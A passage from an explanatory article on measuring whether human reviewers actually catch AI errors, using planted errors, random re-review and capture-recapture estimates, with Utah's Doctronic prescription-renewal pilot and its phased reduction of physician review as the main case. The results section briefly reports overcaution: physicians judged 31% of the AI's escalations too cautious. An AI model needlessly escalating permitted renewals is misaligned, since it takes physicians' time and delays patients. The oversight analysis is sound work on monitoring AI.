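A detection test before deployment shows which errors reviewers can catch, but the model, the incoming work and the reviewers may all change later, so an organisation has to keep testing. It may also want to reduce review if the AI seems reliable. Utah plans to do this with an AI system that renews prescriptions, but its published results mostly show how often physicians agree with the AI, not how many errors they catch.

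### The same override rate can hide different results

Approval and override rates are easy to collect, but like the acceptance rates Xu would monitor, you can't use them to tell good reviewers from bad ones. For example, the nurses at each of two clinics could check 1,000 drafts and reject 50, so both clinics would have the same rates even if one clinic's nurses caught more of the bad drafts.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
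|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 50 | 25 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong drafts sent to patients | 0 | 75 |

Both clinics have an override rate of 5%. Changes in this rate over time are as hard to interpret as the rate itself. If the rate at one clinic falls from 5% to 2%, the model may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking. To tell the difference, the clinic needs another way to find out which drafts were wrong.

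### Planted errors in the live queue

The clinic can prepare correct and incorrect drafts and score the nurses' decisions on them, as it did in the detection test before deployment. Software mixes these test drafts into the queue, where they look like any other draft, and stops them from reaching a patient even if a nurse approves them. Nurses see their results afterwards, so the test also gives them practice.

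If the clinic adds these drafts before the routing step, it can also measure how many errors never reach a nurse.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend scoring detections and false alarms together. They use a standard measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose nurses detect 80% of planted errors in January and reject 10% of the correct drafts, then detect 90% in June but reject 25%. Their *d*′ goes from 2.12 to 1.96. They catch more errors because they reject more of everything, not because they have become better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. The small fall could be chance, since a test with 100 errors and 100 correct drafts has a standard error of about 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example.

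Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors get through. If nurses caught 75% of the planted errors and 300 real errors in a month, there were probably about 400 real errors, and about 100 reached patients. This assumes planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If real errors are subtler, more than 100 got through.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

Experts can re-review a random sample of real outputs to find errors that nobody thought to plant. The sample has to include outputs that no person checked.

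In the earlier workload example, routing sent 300 of 1,200 daily drafts to nurses, and the other 900 went out unchecked, which adds up to 18,000 in 20 working days. Suppose an expert reads 300 of these, which takes 30 hours at six minutes per draft, and finds eight errors, or 2.7%. The clinic can estimate that about 480 of the 18,000 were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 930.

In the same month, the nurses would miss about 144 errors in the drafts they did check. Most of the errors that reached patients would therefore be in drafts nobody had checked, and a clinic that re-reviewed only the drafts its nurses had approved would not find them.

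The expert shouldn't know what the nurse decided. The expert can also make mistakes, and if they catch only 80% of errors, the eight found in the sample would mean about 600 errors in the month instead of 480.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Comparing the errors that two people find independently in the same drafts can also show how many errors they both missed. If a pharmacist finds 30 errors and a physician finds 24, and they have 18 errors in common, together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors.

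The physician found 18 of the pharmacist's 30 errors, or 60%. If the physician found 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, so there are about 40 errors. The pharmacist and the physician therefore both missed about four. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 36 to about 45. An expert also has to confirm each reported error, because false alarms would distort the count.

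The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose the drafts also lack 20 important warnings, and neither reviewer notices. The counts are still 30, 24 and 18, so the estimate is still 40, but the drafts contain 60 errors and both reviewers missed 24 of them.

Reviewers with different strengths have the opposite effect. In the invented audit example, a senior and a manager each found nine of 20 errors. On average, only 3.6 errors would be found by both, which gives an estimate of 9 × 9 / 3.6 = 22.5. Estimating each type of error separately solves this. The estimate for mechanical errors is 6 × 3 / 1.8 = 10, which is correct, and the estimate for conceptual errors is also 10.

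### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Doctronic is a US company whose AI system processes prescription renewals for Utah residents. It covers about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

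The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
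| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. But the agreement specifies 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. That is a much weaker test, because if each patient renewed one drug, physicians would review an average of only 1.3 cases per drug.

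Under its agreement, Doctronic has to report how often the AI approves renewals and how often physicians agree with the AI. The agreement sets no minimum for either figure and does not require Doctronic to report a detection rate.

### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results as percentages and says the sample was small. The table also shows the percentages as cases per 1,000 requests.

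| Result | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| Physician agreed | 91% of these | 655 |
| Physician wanted more information | 9% of these | 65 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% | 280 |
| Physician thought this appropriate | 69% of these | 193 |
| Physician thought this too cautious | 31% of these | 87 |

Like any approval rate, the 91% doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught. If seven of the 720 recommended renewals were unsafe, the physicians could have agreed with the AI 91% of the time whether they caught all seven or none.

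When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed that it was needed. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is inflated because second physicians reviewed only cases in which the first had objected. Per 1,000 renewal requests, they disagreed with about 43 of the 65 objections. If they were as cautious overall as the first physicians, they would also have objected to about 43 of the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved.

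The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company wants to reduce review. The state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

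The unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time but are probably the safer kind of mistake. In its data sheet, the state welcomed overcaution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more medications.

### The medical board's objection

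On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

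The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a physician checked every renewal. The department also says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each reduction in review, and invites the board to examine the agreement rates.

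This answers the board's concern only for phase one. The later phases remove the check the state relied on, and agreement rates can't show whether patients would be safe without it.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' full health records. It recommended that the company ask for access or offer a free telehealth appointment, but let patients decline both. The Office noted that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without full records, and that a strict rule would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It acknowledged that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

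The Office relied partly on the pilot's exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on Doctronic's list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The exclusion therefore seems to offer less protection than the Office suggests.

### The position in late 2026

Physicians still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). In July, the company expected to move to full automation soon (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The founders had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Either far fewer did, or the state required full review well beyond the first 250 patients.

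Utah has clarified liability terms, improved access to records and removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state removed two drugs. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group.

Utah is repeating the phased design. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, those for the next 400 patients weekly after it has sent them, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. August AI's refill pilot also moves from review before a refill to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).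 The state hopes that outside evaluators will help it set safety standards (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)).

### What an error-free trial can show

Suppose physicians had found no errors in 250 cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 250 correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 errors.

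For a quick estimate, divide three by the number of cases. The exact limits are:

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 (Nolla's first phase) | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A 3% limit may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be much more worrying for blood thinners. If only 20 of Doctronic's first 250 cases involved blood thinners, the error rate for those drugs could still be almost 14%, even with no errors in those 20 cases.

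These limits also assume that the physicians notice every error. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts. If Utah's reviewers missed the same share, the limit after 250 cases with no errors found would be about 3.6%.

The trial also has to resemble later use. The first patients may differ from those who join later, and the AI may change. If Doctronic tunes the system to approve cases it now escalates, the earlier renewals provide little evidence about those cases. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget.

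Monthly samples are a weak safeguard against such changes. If 1% of renewals are wrong and physicians check 50 in a month, the sample has a 61% chance of containing no wrong renewals. The state would have to combine several months of results and start again after each major update.

### Whether the physician's agreement is independent

Doctronic's reviewers assess the AI's clinical reasoning as well as its recommendation, so they presumably read that reasoning before they decide. Reading it first makes automation bias more likely, as Jain and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment.

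The reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem and the AI doesn't ask, the physician may agree with reasoning that is sound but based on an incomplete history.

A patient's kidney function can worsen until their usual dose of apixaban is too high. According to the Office's memorandum, pharmacy records do not reliably include kidney test results, allergies or recent hospital stays. Some reviewers noticed that a result was missing and asked for it, but a physician who relies on the AI's summary can't see that the dose is now too high.

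The physicians' agreement therefore shows that the AI's recommendation looked reasonable to another reader, but it isn't an independent check on whether the renewal was right. The review is still useful because a physician can catch a drug interaction that the AI overlooked. The reviewers also questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they were not approving everything.

According to the state's slides, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This would be stronger evidence if the clinicians had formed their opinions separately. If they read the same AI summary, it may have misled them in the same way.

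Utah could test whether physicians defer to the AI by hiding its recommendation and reasoning from them in a random half of cases. If agreement fell from 91% to 80%, part of the original agreement probably came from deference. For a smaller sample, a physician could interview the patient again and obtain the full record, which would also reveal facts that the AI had missed. Planted cases with a known dangerous interaction would directly measure how often physicians detect one.

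### How reviewers lose the skill to check

Less review also means less practice for the reviewers. If the AI later starts to fail, the organisation will need people who can still find its errors. Gan and Gan describe this with a simple model, in which verification capacity means the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the automated checker. The capacity in the next period is

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *qK*ₜ + *u*ₜ,

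where *K*ₜ is the capacity now, *q* is the share that survives, and *u*ₜ is what practice and training add. Suppose a team starts with 100 units and loses 10% each period. If practice and training add 10 units, it stays at 100. If the AI takes over half of that practice and training adds nothing extra, the team falls to 95, then 90.5, and eventually approaches 50.

A better AI checker can make this worse. Human skill adds less while the checker is working, so an organisation has less reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that weigh the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors. The table shows the share of errors the simulated organisations detect.

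| AI checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most accurate | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In a model with assumed costs, the organisation with the best checker kept no routine practice, so it did worst when the checker failed. In reality, a good AI tool might also teach its users something.

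Retraining after a failure may come too late. If a team loses 10% of its capacity each period and new training takes four periods to help, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the capacity it needs to avoid falling below the requirement before the training takes effect. The team can flag more outputs while it waits. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%.

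The closest clinical evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Gan and Gan discuss. Several colonoscopy centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

The study was observational, so the fall may have causes other than lost skill. Doctors may have put in less effort without the AI, or the later patients may have been different. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, so it depends partly on how many patients have one. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma and doctors found one in 71% of those patients, for a detection rate of 28.4%. With the same skill, the rate would fall to 22.4% if only 31.5% of the later patients had one. That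 would be a large change in patients, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule it out.

Gan and Gan propose a stronger design, in which teams receive an AI tool in random order and researchers repeatedly test them without it. A separate randomised training programme could show whether extra practice prevents a decline.

Some industries already require practice. To keep an active licence, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Operators also take an annual operating test. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, recommends that office workers get similar practice without AI.

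Organisations also have to check that the practice happens. In 2013, US aviation regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulators were poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

A clinic could have each nurse answer some messages without AI every week, then use planted errors to test whether that is enough to maintain their ability to spot mistakes. In Utah, reviewing physicians who only approve AI renewals may slowly lose the ability to recognise a bad one. The risk is probably lower for those who also treat patients, because they will keep making prescribing decisions of their own.
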